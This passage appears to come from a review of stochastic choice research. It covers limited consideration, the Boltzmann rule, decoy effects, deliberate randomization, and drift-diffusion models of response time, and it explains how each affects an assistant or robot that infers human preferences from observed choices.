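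The estimates for the rare goods are imprecise, and the students' consideration sets came from the same kind of random process that the third analysis assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover attention if attention works this way, but not that shoppers' attention actually does.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also applied the method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90 percent of members stay with their plan. They asked what would happen if the programme automatically moved people to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If members considered every plan and stayed because switching is a burden, they would opt out. The estimates instead showed a great deal of inattention, but also that getting used to a new plan is a real burden. Moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, while moving only those who would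 save at least $300 would bring large benefits. An assistant that finds a cheaper option that its user overlooked must likewise weigh the savings against the burden of switching.

In field data, researchers can't see which options a person considered, so they have to infer them. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, studied 7,736 American households buying car and home insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a loss that it pays itself, and a lower deductible came with a higher premium. For collision insurance, the options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. The researchers estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and 92 percent considered the $500 one, but far fewer considered the lower ones. If households had considered all five options, $250 would most often have been their best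 choice.

When the researchers assumed that households considered nearly every option, their estimate of average risk aversion fell by 32 percent. A household with the higher estimate would pay $431 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000, while a household with the lower estimate would pay $300. The estimate fell because some people buy little cover only because they never looked at the alternatives, and assuming that they did look makes them seem not to mind risk.

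The popularity of the $200 deductible is evidence that something other than noise around the best option affected households' choices. Going from $250 to $200 cost as much as going from $200 to $100, so for almost every household either $100 or $250 was better than $200, whatever its attitude to risk. Yet households chose $200 about as often as $100 and $250 combined. A logit model can't produce this pattern even if risk aversion varies across households, because it always gives a better option a higher probability. A model of limited consideration can produce it if people often consider $200 and seldom consider $100 or $250. But the researchers had no direct record of which options households looked at, and the data would look the same if households liked $200 for some other reason.

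### Similar options

The Boltzmann rule can also go wrong when a person considers every option, if some of the options are nearly the same. This happens because of Luce's condition of constant ratios, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The formula keeps the ratio of train to red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3. More plausibly, the traveller still takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Gérard Debreu made this objection to Luce in 1960, using two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony instead of the buses.

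In random utility terms, the mistake is to give each option its own independent shock. A traveller who can't face a crowded bus today will avoid one of any colour, so adding a second bus doesn't create another chance for a bus to beat the train. An assistant that ignores this will wrongly infer from shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 that the train has an advantage of β × gap = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 over either bus. With ten colours of bus, it would infer an advantage of 2.30, even though the traveller is as willing to go by bus as before.

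The plausible answer also depends on why the traveller's choices vary. Manzini and Mariotti point out that under limited attention a second bus can draw travellers away from the train. Suppose the traveller prefers the bus, never misses the train, and notices any given bus half the time. With one bus, the split is 50–50. With two, they miss both only a quarter of the time:

| Account of the 50–50 split | Train | Red bus | Blue bus |
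|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The traveller treats the buses as one option | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The traveller prefers the bus but notices each one half the time | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

If the traveller instead prefers the train and notices it half the time, adding a second bus leaves the train's share at 1/2. So a designer can't correct for duplicates just by identifying which options are alike.

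Duplicates are a bigger problem in robotics, where a person's options are often paths through space. Any path has countless neighbours that differ from it by a few millimetres, and some regions have room for more paths than others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how this affects predictions. They showed people recruited online a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a short path around it. The first version had one good path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and people chose the left one 47.5 percent of the time. A different group saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. Given the first result, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the left path's share would fall to 23 percent, but it fell only to 41 percent.

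Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(path) ∝ exp(r(path)) / Σ s(path, other)

The sum runs over all the paths, including the path itself, and s is a similarity score that decreases as two paths' features differ more. If three paths on the right count as identical, each has a crowding of 3 and they share the weight of a single path. LESS therefore predicts that the left path keeps its 47.5 percent share. The data are statistically compatible with this prediction and not with the Boltzmann prediction. But the second result comes from only 37 people, so the left path's true share could be from about 25 to 57 percent. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right over the other two, which neither model predicts.

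The crowding affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. When a person demonstrates a path with many close neighbours, the Boltzmann rule treats them as good options that the person turned down, so the demonstration looks like weak evidence for any particular reward. A demonstration in a sparse region looks like strong evidence, even if the person cared no more about that path. The effect is partly arbitrary, because a robot can't list every possible path and has to compare the demonstration with a random sample of paths.

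Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a mug, then repeated the inference with different samples of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule from a single demonstration if the samples contained up to 100 paths. With 300 or more, there was no difference. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent, probably because the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its answer every time. The experiment couldn't show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. In simulations, where the true reward was known, each model did better on data it had generated.

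### Decoys

The blue bus breaks Luce's condition but not regularity, because adding it doesn't make any existing option more likely to be chosen. In some experiments, adding an option has done so. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that they could make people choose a product more often by adding a decoy, a product that is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than its rival. Dan Ariely gives a well-known example in *Predictably Irrational* (2008). He asked 100 students to choose between an online subscription to The Economist for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. Only 32 chose the combination. When he added a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 students in 100 chose the combination.

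Such an increase rules out Manzini and Mariotti's model too, because it is a random utility model even though it describes attention. The decoy may have made the students more likely to notice the combination, but then attention depends on the menu, and the choices no longer reveal the ranking unless the model limits how attention can vary between menus. The decoy may also have given the students a reason to think the combination was good value. An assistant would infer a strong preference for print from the menu with the decoy and a preference against print from the menu without it.

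It is unclear how often this happens outside such examples. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect mainly when numbers described every attribute of the products. It usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. In work published the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried to produce the effect 91 times and got a reliable one 11 times. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse and don't already have a strong preference between the other options. The experiments are better evidence that regularity can fail than that it usually does.

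### When an assistant assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) applies these questions to robots that use Jeon and colleagues' framework of reward-rational choice. It begins with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

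The robot quickly becomes confident in this conclusion. If it assumes β = 1 and considers only two hypotheses, that the flashy pack is better by one unit or that the cheap one is, ten purchases of the flashy pack bring the odds in its favour to about 22,000 to 1. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only the flashy pack, it would learn nothing from the purchases, because the shopper would have bought that pack under either hypothesis.

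Freedman and colleagues then simulated people and robots in small grid worlds containing lava. The simulated person wanted to reach a goal while avoiding lava and unnecessary steps, and demonstrated the best path among those they considered. The robot inferred the reward from this path using the Boltzmann rule, but with the wrong set of alternatives. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one using the right set.

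In the worst case, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. The person had considered only two bad paths and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained this path but not the other, and every other path in it was shorter and crossed less lava. The person seemed to have turned down every better path, so the robot inferred that they wanted long routes through lava. This can happen only if the best path is missing from the person's set and the person considered something that the robot left out. Average regret was 2.06 with this kind of error, compared with 0.23 when the best path was also missing from the person's set but the robot's set included everything the person had considered. A few very bad cases account for much of the difference, since most wrong sets didn't change what the robot did and typical regret was zero for every kind of error.

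Other errors do no harm on average. Suppose the best path is in both the person's actual set of options and the set the robot assumes, so the person would demonstrate it whichever set they had. The robot tends to become overconfident if it assumes too few alternatives and underconfident if it assumes too many. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the robot is as likely to mistake a set X for Y as Y for X, the gains and losses cancel exactly. An individual mistake can still do harm, or it can help by making the robot more confident of something true.

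They suggest that designers should err towards assuming large sets of options, which makes the disastrous kind of error less likely. This advice works best when the person noticed the best option, which the peanut shopper did not. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person might also have considered a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. That one extra path led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. Large sets also contain more near-duplicates, which distort the Boltzmann probabilities as Bobu and colleagues describe.

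A robot can sometimes detect the error, most obviously when the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible. It can also check its assumptions with the person. In the running example, the assistant could wait until the person picks B and then point out that A is available. The person will switch if they had overlooked A and keep B if they wanted it that day.

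## Near-indifference and deliberate randomization

If the assistant points out that A is available and the person still picks B a quarter of the time, inattention isn't the explanation. The person sees both options and doesn't settle on one. At least four states of mind could lead to this:

- Exact indifference: A and B are worth the same to the person, so anything can settle the choice. The split need not be even. Someone who reaches for whatever is on the left will pick A 75 times in 100 if A is there 75 times.
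- A weak preference: A is worth slightly more, but noise in the person's judgment or mood sometimes reverses the choice.
- An incomplete preference: the person can't rank A and B, but doesn't regard them as equally good either. Many people are in this position when one job pays better and another is more interesting.
- A wish for a mixture: the person would rather have some chance of each option than either one for certain.

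An assistant could try to tell these apart by making B slightly better, by letting the person say "either is fine" and then tossing a coin, or by charging for the coin:

| State | B gets slightly better | Free coin | Coin that costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | Picks B every time | Accepts if it saves any effort | Refuses |
| Weak preference for A | Picks B a little more often | Refuses, unless choosing is more trouble than the difference is worth | Refuses, with the same exception |
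| Incomplete preference | May go on splitting as before | May accept, to be rid of a choice they can't settle | May pay for the same reason |
| Wish for a mixture | Still mixes, with somewhat more B | Accepts if 50–50 is close to the mixture they want | Pays up to what the mixture is worth, unless they can mix for free |

Only exact indifference sharply predicts the effect of improving B, because any gain, however small, should end the split. Under the Boltzmann rule, a gain that lowers β × gap from 1.10 to 1.00 only reduces A's share from 75 to 73 percent, and the assistant would need thousands of choices to detect the change. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this test, counting randomization as more than tie-breaking if it continues when either option becomes a little worse. Passing this test rules out exact indifference, but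 a person with a weak or incomplete preference would pass too.

People rarely look exactly indifferent. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants compared a sure payment with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could choose the probability of getting each option. On average, they wanted to mix the two options at every sure payment between $5.30 and $12. Someone who prefers more money to less, and who mixes only when indifferent, would do so at only one amount.

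### Asking the same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their choices on purpose. They gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely payouts. In three pairs, one lottery was "dominated", meaning the other was better whatever the participant's attitude to risk. Three more pairs were "easy", such as $4.25 for certain against a lottery that usually paid less than a dollar. The remaining four were "hard", such as an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 against a lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80.

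The students first saw each pair three times, with other questions in between and no warning about repeats. They also saw each pair once with the option of a coin toss, which cost five cents. Later they faced seven of the pairs again, three times in a row, this time knowing about the repetition. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so a student who chose one lottery once and the other twice in those three rounds had in effect built a new lottery, with a one-third chance of playing the first and a two-thirds chance of playing the second.

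Ninety percent of the students chose inconsistently on at least one pair when the repetitions were far apart, compared with 71 percent when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all of the inconsistency was on hard pairs. Twenty-nine percent of the students paid for a coin flip at least once.

The share of students who were inconsistent at least once rises with the number of questions, so it can make the habit look more common than it is. On any single hard pair, 39 to 51 percent of students were inconsistent when the repetitions were far apart, and 33 to 48 percent were when they came in a row. These shares are still large, and the result also held outside the main experiment. Half of 26 students varied their answers when a single hard question had ten times the stakes. Answers also varied for 34 percent of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and for 42 percent of 57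 choosing how to divide money among three people.

The announced repetitions are the main evidence that the variation was deliberate. Tastes that change with mood are unlikely to change twice within a few seconds. Someone who makes errors because evidence about the options builds up noisily has little reason to gather it again for a question they have just answered. The students seemed to decide only once. When a hard pair was repeated in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds over the first choice and 2 seconds over each of the others. Of the 52 students who varied their answers in this part and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 79 percent said they had done it on purpose, and only one said they were indifferent.

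But this argument assumes that noise stays fixed between consecutive questions, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out new noise each time. The explanations also don't always show that people wanted a mixture. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which fits a weak or incomplete preference just as well.

### Hedging between several utilities

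Under expected utility, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two, so nobody should pay for a coin toss. To explain why someone might, Agranov and Ortoleva use a model called Cautious Stochastic Choice, in which the person has a set W of utility functions for money and isn't sure which to trust. For each function v in the set, the person works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that would be equally good. They then go by the lowest:

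V(L) = the minimum, over every v in W, of v⁻¹(E[v(L)])

Here E[v(L)] is the expected utility of lottery L under v, and v⁻¹ converts it back into dollars. The person chooses the mixture of the menu's options that has the highest V.

Suppose A pays $39 with probability 1/4 and $3 otherwise, while B pays $24 with probability 9/10 and nothing otherwise. The person has two utility functions. One counts dollars at face value but treats coming away with nothing as badly as losing $156. The other counts the first $12 in full and each further dollar as one-ninth of a dollar. The certainty equivalents are then:

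| Lottery | Utility that dreads getting nothing | Utility that discounts large sums | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| B | $6 | $12 | $6 |
| A or B, by a fair coin | $9 | $9 | $9 |

The coin toss raises the cautious value from $6 to $9, so this person would pay almost $3 for the toss. If they face the choice several times and only one of their picks counts, they can get the same protection for free by alternating. That may be why some people who vary their choices never pay for a coin toss.

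The same person also violates regularity. Let C be a sure payment of $8. Offered only A and C, the person always picks C, because any share of A lowers the cautious value below $8. If B is also available, an even mixture of A and B is worth $9, so the person picks A half the time and never picks C. Adding B therefore raises A's share from 0 to 50 percent.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if a person in their model mixes for any reason other than breaking ties, their choices violate regularity on some menu. In the example, A and B are attractive together because each makes up for the other's weakness, whereas in a random utility model an option is chosen only when its own utility is highest. A Boltzmann learner would be misled, inferring from the small menu that C is far better than A and from the large one that A is far better than C, although the person's values never changed.

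A liking for mixtures doesn't always have this effect. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, which leads to the logit rule, the person likes spreading their choices for its own sake, and regularity holds. In the cautious model, the person cares only about the final chances of each prize. That model can't explain decoys, because an option clearly worse than another on the menu is never part of the best mixture, so adding it changes nothing.

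### Were the hard pairs just close in value?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistency is what we would expect from noisy choices between options of similar value. They first note that the lotteries in the original experiment's hard pairs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in expected value, while those in the easy pairs differed by at least 15. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the hard pairs after a pilot in which people decided slowly and split about evenly. Slow decisions and even splits are both signs of a small difference in value.

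This matters because Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little of the inconsistency. Their analysis included both the difference and the label "hard" or "easy". Because there were no pairs in the middle, the label already gives most of the information about the difference, so adding the difference explains little more.

To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran an experiment with 103 students and 37 pairs of lotteries, 30 of them new. Each student saw every pair four times, never twice in a row. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so they didn't use the same choices to measure both utility and consistency. All but three students were inconsistent at least once, but the four choices differed in only 18.8 percent of the 3,811 combinations of student and pair. Choices were more consistent for pairs whose lotteries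 were further apart in expected utility, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs.

In the second part, the students chose an urn with four balls for each pair of lotteries, and the balls could stand for either lottery in any proportion. Four repeated choices can produce the same proportions, so a student who had been mixing on purpose could now ask for the same mixture directly. The students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, but it matched their earlier choices in only 15 percent of those cases.

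An exact match is a strict requirement. A student who wanted a 50–50 mixture and tossed a mental coin on each of the four occasions would pick each lottery twice only 37.5 percent of the time. The students also didn't know during the first part that they would see each pair four times. In 581 of the 945 cases, or 61 percent, the student who now asked for a mixture had earlier picked the same lottery all four times, which is stronger evidence against the idea that people had been mixing on purpose.

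The two kinds of behavior were correlated. Students asked for a mixture in 51 percent of the cases where their earlier choices had varied, and in 19 percent of the cases where they hadn't. A wish for mixtures could explain this, but so could the options being close in value, which makes people more likely both to waver and to accept a random draw. In the other 49 percent of the inconsistent cases, the student turned down all three mixtures, which were free. Deliberate mixing probably doesn't explain those cases, unless the student's wishes had changed between the two parts.

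The second experiment tested the common cause directly. It offered 225 people the same 37 pairs of lotteries, with a free coin toss as a third option. Each pair came up twice, once as before and once with a "tax" that halved every payout, with taxed and untaxed pairs mixed in random order. Halving the payouts brings the two lotteries closer in value, at least for most plausible attitudes to risk. People chose the coin 4.7 percent of the time without the tax and 5.5 percent with it. The increase is statistically clear but tiny, and most people rarely or never chose the coin in either version.

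In the third experiment, 221 people faced the seven pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row. They saw each pair four times without a coin and four times with one, which was offered once for free and once each at 10, 30 and 50 pence. Their choices without the coin were inconsistent in 32 percent of cases. They took the coin 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it wasn't, and 165 people never paid for it.

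The remaining 56 people, or 25 percent, paid for a coin at least once, close to the 29 percent in the original experiment. The two teams found much the same behavior but summarized it differently. About a quarter of people will sometimes pay to randomize, but far too rarely to account for the inconsistency in ordinary repeated choices. In this experiment, the difference in expected utility also didn't significantly predict who would take the coin, which weakens the claim that both behaviors have the same cause. But the experiment had only seven pairs, again with none in the middle, so it wasn't well suited to detecting such a link.

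Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when the option is explicit, and call the original results on announced repetitions "convincing evidence" of this. Their own experiments only repeated questions far apart, so they don't overturn those results. But the researchers suggest that announcing the repeats may have led students to think they were supposed to vary their answers. They also asked participants in the third experiment about their reasons. Most of those who had noticed the repeats said they had tried to be consistent, but ten people described hedging or something like it.

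Hedging also happens outside the laboratory. The German university admissions system once required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time and counted only one, chosen at random. As Agranov and Ortoleva recount, 14 percent of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even when they had no strategic reason to.

### Paying to choose, and getting one's own mixture back

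Charging for a coin flip may miss some people who randomize deliberately, because they can randomize in their heads for free. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, therefore charged participants for making the choice themselves. Participants compared a bet with a series of alternatives, and each time could pay 0.10 yuan to choose between the two or let a computer choose at random for free. Nearly 78 percent let the computer choose at least once.

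The fee limits what this shows. Leaving the choice to a fair coin loses, on average, half the difference in value between the options. Someone who cares only about the money should therefore take the free draw rather than pay the fee if the difference is below 0.20 yuan, even if they know exactly which option they prefer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that the procedure adjusted each alternative in response to earlier answers, which led participants towards pairs they valued almost equally. A person who lets the computer decide over a range of several yuan seems to lack a clear preference, but the method can't show whether they want a mixture or just can't rank the options.

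Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tried to separate these explanations by offering people the mixtures they had made. Suppose a person sets a slider to 70 percent lottery A and 30 percent lottery B. Later they divide the weight between A and a single lottery with the same chances as that mixture. If they had wanted the mixture, they should put all the weight on the single lottery. If the 70 percent only expressed a leaning towards A, they should put more than half on A.

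Adeney recruited 900 people for three versions of the experiment. In the main version, 15 percent of the mixed answers fitted a wish for the mixture, while 76 percent fitted a noisy preference for one of the lotteries. The second figure is less decisive than it seems, because the noisy-preference account allows a much wider range of answers. Random answers to the later questions would have fitted that account 69 percent of the time and a wish for the mixture 18 percent of the time. In another version, people knew that one of the two lotteries would be the one they had made or the one the computer had chosen for them. The share that fitted a wish for the mixture rose to 24 percent, which is above the chance level. Some people in the main version may not have recognized their own mixture.

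The experiment also included a rough test for incomplete preferences, which let people skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture instead. They skipped about 9 percent of the initial questions in the main version. If they couldn't rank A and B, they should also have had trouble ranking A against a mixture of the two, but they answered 76 percent of the follow-up questions. This is only weak evidence against incomplete preferences, since people may answer a question just because they were asked, as annotators with no opinion often do.

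Adeney concludes that an analyst who wants to serve people well should usually give them the option they choose most often, rather than a mixture that matches how often they choose each option. For the assistant, that means supplying A every time. This is a reasonable default for choices like these lotteries, but it would fail for the minority who want the mixture and for anyone whose tastes change from day to day.

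Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, looked for signs of planning in people's mouse movements. They repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students and measured how far the cursor strayed from a straight line to the chosen option, since a detour suggests that the other option still attracted the person. Of the students, 84 percent were inconsistent at least once when repetitions were far apart, and 65 percent were when repetitions came in a row. The cursor strayed about as much on each distant repetition. When the repetitions were in a row and announced, it strayed a good deal on the first choice and much less on the next two, as if the students were carrying out a plan.

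Adamo and Coricelli interpret the steady pattern on distant repetitions as deliberate too, but it would look much the same if people found the choice equally hard each time and random noise settled it anew. On announced repetitions, the cursor strayed further when students switched than when they repeated their first choice, which is odd if they had already planned the switch. On hard pairs, whether a student varied their choices in one condition did not reliably predict whether they did so in the other, so the two kinds of inconsistency may have different causes. The researchers also fitted two simple models to the choices, one with random errors and one in which people toss a coin when nearly indifferent, but the comparison was inconclusive.

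### Consistency and the size of the value gap

The Boltzmann rule predicts that people choose more consistently when the difference in value is larger. The 37 pairs in the first experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow a simple check, using expected values in points:

| Pairs | Average difference in expected value | Cases with inconsistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (4 pairs) | 5 | 50% |
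| New (30 pairs) | 16 | 16% |
| Easy (2 pairs) | 33 | 1.5% |
| One lottery dominated (1 pair) | 5 | 4% |

The last row doesn't fit. Students chose between a sure 103 points and a sure 98, and almost all of them took the 103 every time, even though the average hard pair also differed by 5 points. If all the students had shared one choice probability for each kind of pair, the Boltzmann rule would give a β × gap of about 1.65 for the hard pairs and 4.6 for this one. An assistant with a fixed β would infer that the 5 extra points mattered nearly three times as much as the choice between the hard lotteries, when they were merely easier to see. The researchers recognize that any model that adds independent noise to each option's utility has this problem. Models that put the noise in the person's attitude to risk avoid it, because no attitude to risk makes 98 points better than 103.

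The relationship is also much weaker for individuals than for averages. The difference in expected utility explained only about 5 percent of the variation in consistency from case to case. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because four choices give only a rough measure of consistency, but an assistant usually has even fewer choices from the person it serves.

In the other three rows, consistency rises with the difference in value, as the Boltzmann rule predicts. The pattern also holds in the researchers' third experiment, and when they use each student's estimated utilities in place of expected values. Many other curves, including Thurstone's normal one, also rise with the difference in value, so the result supports the direction of the relationship but not the exponential formula specifically. If a person splits 60–40 on one pair of gambles and 95–5 on another that is about as hard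 to compare, the assistant has some reason to think the second choice matters more to them.

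## Confusion: noisy judgment, limited attention and response times

In the lottery experiments, the researchers couldn't mark an inconsistent answer as an error because they didn't know what the participants really preferred. Some of the inconsistency may have been confusion, meaning that a person has a stable preference but judges it noisily. The values of A and B to that person don't change, but each time they compare the two, they misjudge the difference by a random amount and pick whichever seems better. If A is truly better, the 25 picks of B in the running case are mistakes. To study such mistakes, researchers need a task in which they already know what the person wants.

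### Choosing the longer line

Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, paid people for choosing the longer of two lines. The lines were 120 to 320 pixels long, and the two in a pair differed by 1 to 40 pixels. The screen showed only one line at a time, but participants could click back and forth as often as they liked. In half of the trials, the pay ranged from $0 for the shortest possible line to $20 for the longest, and in the other half it ranged from $0 to $10. Each participant received the pay for one random trial of each kind. The analysis covers 119 people, who made 120 choices each.

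Accuracy rose gradually with the difference in length. Each extra pixel raised the chance of a correct choice by about 2.3 percentage points on average. A companion experiment, which Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, ran with two to six lines at three levels of difficulty, gives the error rates for two lines:

| Difficulty | Chose the longer line | Errors | β × gap under the Boltzmann rule |
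|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.2% | 2.8% | 3.55 |
| Medium | 82.6% | 17.4% | 1.56 |
| Difficult | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0.14 |

The larger menus test Luce's condition of constant ratios. People found the longest line 78 percent of the time with two lines and 63 percent of the time with six. But at medium difficulty, among picks of one of the two longest lines, the longest got 83 percent with two lines and 81 percent with six, close to the constant share the Boltzmann rule predicts. Lines are a favourable case for the rule, though, because misjudging one line has little to do with misjudging another, whereas the red and blue buses gain and lose appeal together.

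The two pay scales are a harder test. If reward is money and β is fixed, doubling every payment doubles every gap in reward, so odds of 3 to 1 should become 9 to 1. In the two-line experiment, people looked at the lines more often and took slightly longer when the pay was higher, but they were no more accurate. The estimated effect on accuracy is −0.3 percentage points, and the data rule out a gain of much more than 1 point. A difference of 40 pixels was worth $4 on one scale and $2 on the other, and people were equally consistent about both. An assistant that inferred the amount of money at stake from consistency would be wrong by a factor of two.

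Duffy and Smith also asked whether the errors were logistic, as the Boltzmann rule requires, or normal, as Thurstone assumed. They fitted both kinds of noise in 18 versions of the analysis, and logistic noise fit the data better in 17. To check the method, they simulated data with known noise and found that they could identify the right kind in at least 92 percent of simulations.

Some of this advantage may come from pooling people's data. If people have normal noise but some judge lengths better than others, their combined errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, which makes them look more logistic. This problem couldn't arise in the simulations because every simulated person was identical. In the simplest analysis of the real data, logistic noise fit better by 52 points on a standard measure of fit. The difference fell to 6 points when each person had their own sensitivity and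 their own bias towards the left or right line. Allowing for each person's bias improved the same measure by about 1,100 points, far more than changing the shape of the noise did.

### When attention is costly

Participants could have kept looking at the lines, but at some point they stopped and chose. Economists explain this with rational inattention, the idea that people stop gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that rational inattention leads to a modified logit rule.

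In their model, the person starts with expectations about what A and B might be worth. They can then learn anything they like about the true values, at a cost of λ for each unit by which they reduce their uncertainty. (The model measures uncertainty by entropy.) If they choose what to learn so that the expected value of their pick, minus the cost, is as high as possible, their choices follow

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = [r(A) − r(B)] / λ + ln [p₀(A) / p₀(B)]

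The first term on the right is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, so people for whom attention takes less effort choose more consistently. In the second term, p₀(A) is the probability of picking A averaged over all the situations the person thinks they might be in. It reflects what they expected before they looked, and the ratio p₀(A)/p₀(B) is their prior odds of picking A over B.

Suppose λ is 1. The person expects A to be better by 1.10 on half of all occasions, B to be better by 1.10 on 30 percent, and the two to be equal on the other 20 percent. The best strategy then has p₀(A) = 75 percent, and the formula gives:

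| True situation | How often | Gap / λ | Log of prior odds | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1.10 | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% |
| A and B are equal | 20% | 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| B is better by 1.10 | 30% | −1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |

When A and B are worth the same, the person still picks A three times in four. Those 3-to-1 odds come entirely from what the person expected. An assistant that applied the ordinary Boltzmann rule would infer that A is worth 1.10 more to them. When B is actually worth 1.10 more, it would infer that the person is indifferent. An annotator who expects longer responses to be better could produce the same pattern without reading either response closely.

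The model also predicts that people become more accurate when more is at stake, but this didn't happen with the lines. Duffy and Smith cite several experiments in which higher pay did improve accuracy, mostly ones where people could count dots or other things. So the model is better at explaining errors that more effort would remove than errors that come from the limits of eyesight.

Some errors may come from similar limits in how people perceive numbers. In an experiment published in 2021, Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford offered people a choice between a sure amount of money and a 58 percent chance of a larger amount. How often people took the gamble depended on the ratio of the two amounts and hardly at all on their size. They chose a chance at $20 over a sure $10 about as often as a chance at $40 over a sure $20. A Boltzmann rule with money as the reward and a fixed β can't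 produce this, because doubling both amounts would double the gap in expected value and change how often people gamble.

Khaw, Li and Woodford suggest that people represent amounts of money imprecisely, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and compensate by pulling each impression towards the amounts they usually see. This makes large prizes seem smaller than they are. Suppose someone who only wants the highest average payment is choosing between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger prize. They should accept the gamble once the prize is 1.72 times the sure amount, but if the pull shrinks differences on the logarithmic scale by a quarter, they will hold out for 2.07 times. An assistant would then conclude that they dislike risk, and would turn down gambles on their behalf that they would want if they saw the numbers clearly.

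### Evidence that builds up over time

A confused person can often make fewer mistakes by thinking for longer, so the time they take is also evidence about what they want. In the drift-diffusion model, the person keeps a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero. At each moment it moves towards A at an average rate v, called the drift, and also moves up or down at random. The person picks A when the total reaches b and picks B when it reaches −b. A large drift means that A is clearly better, while a high threshold b means that the person is cautious. If we choose units so that the random part adds a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

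P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with v as the value gap and 2b in place of β. So in this model the "rationality parameter" measures how cautious the person is.

In the running case, odds of 3 to 1 mean that 2bv = ln 3, so bv is 0.55. Many combinations of drift and threshold have this product, but they take different amounts of time:

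| Threshold b | Drift v | Picks A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 75% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 90% | 2.9 |

The first two people choose A equally often, but the first has twice the strength of preference and half the caution. The third prefers A exactly as strongly as the first does, and is more consistent only because they gather more evidence. An assistant that knows the mean time can separate the two quantities. It gets bv from the choices and then the threshold from

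b² = mean time × bv / tanh(bv)

This still doesn't measure value on its own, because the drift is relative to the noise. If two options are hard to compare, the drift is low even when one of them is much better.

With a fixed threshold, the model predicts that wrong choices take as long as right ones. But with two lines on the screen, people took 8.1 seconds on average when they were right and 9.9 seconds when they were wrong. Much of this difference is because people are slower and make more mistakes on hard pairs. When Duffy and Smith adjusted for the difficulty, the number of lines and the person, wrong choices still took longer, but by much less, and the difference shrank over the trials.

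*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) offers an explanation. In the basic model, the person knows how large the gap between the options is but not which option is ahead. In the paper's model, the person doesn't know the size of the gap either, and each moment of thought lowers their utility by the same amount. If they have thought for a long time without a clear result, the options are probably close, so they have little to gain from choosing correctly. They therefore settle for weaker evidence, and their late choices are more often wrong. This model fits the data better, but its threshold falls during a single decision, so the formulas above are only approximate.

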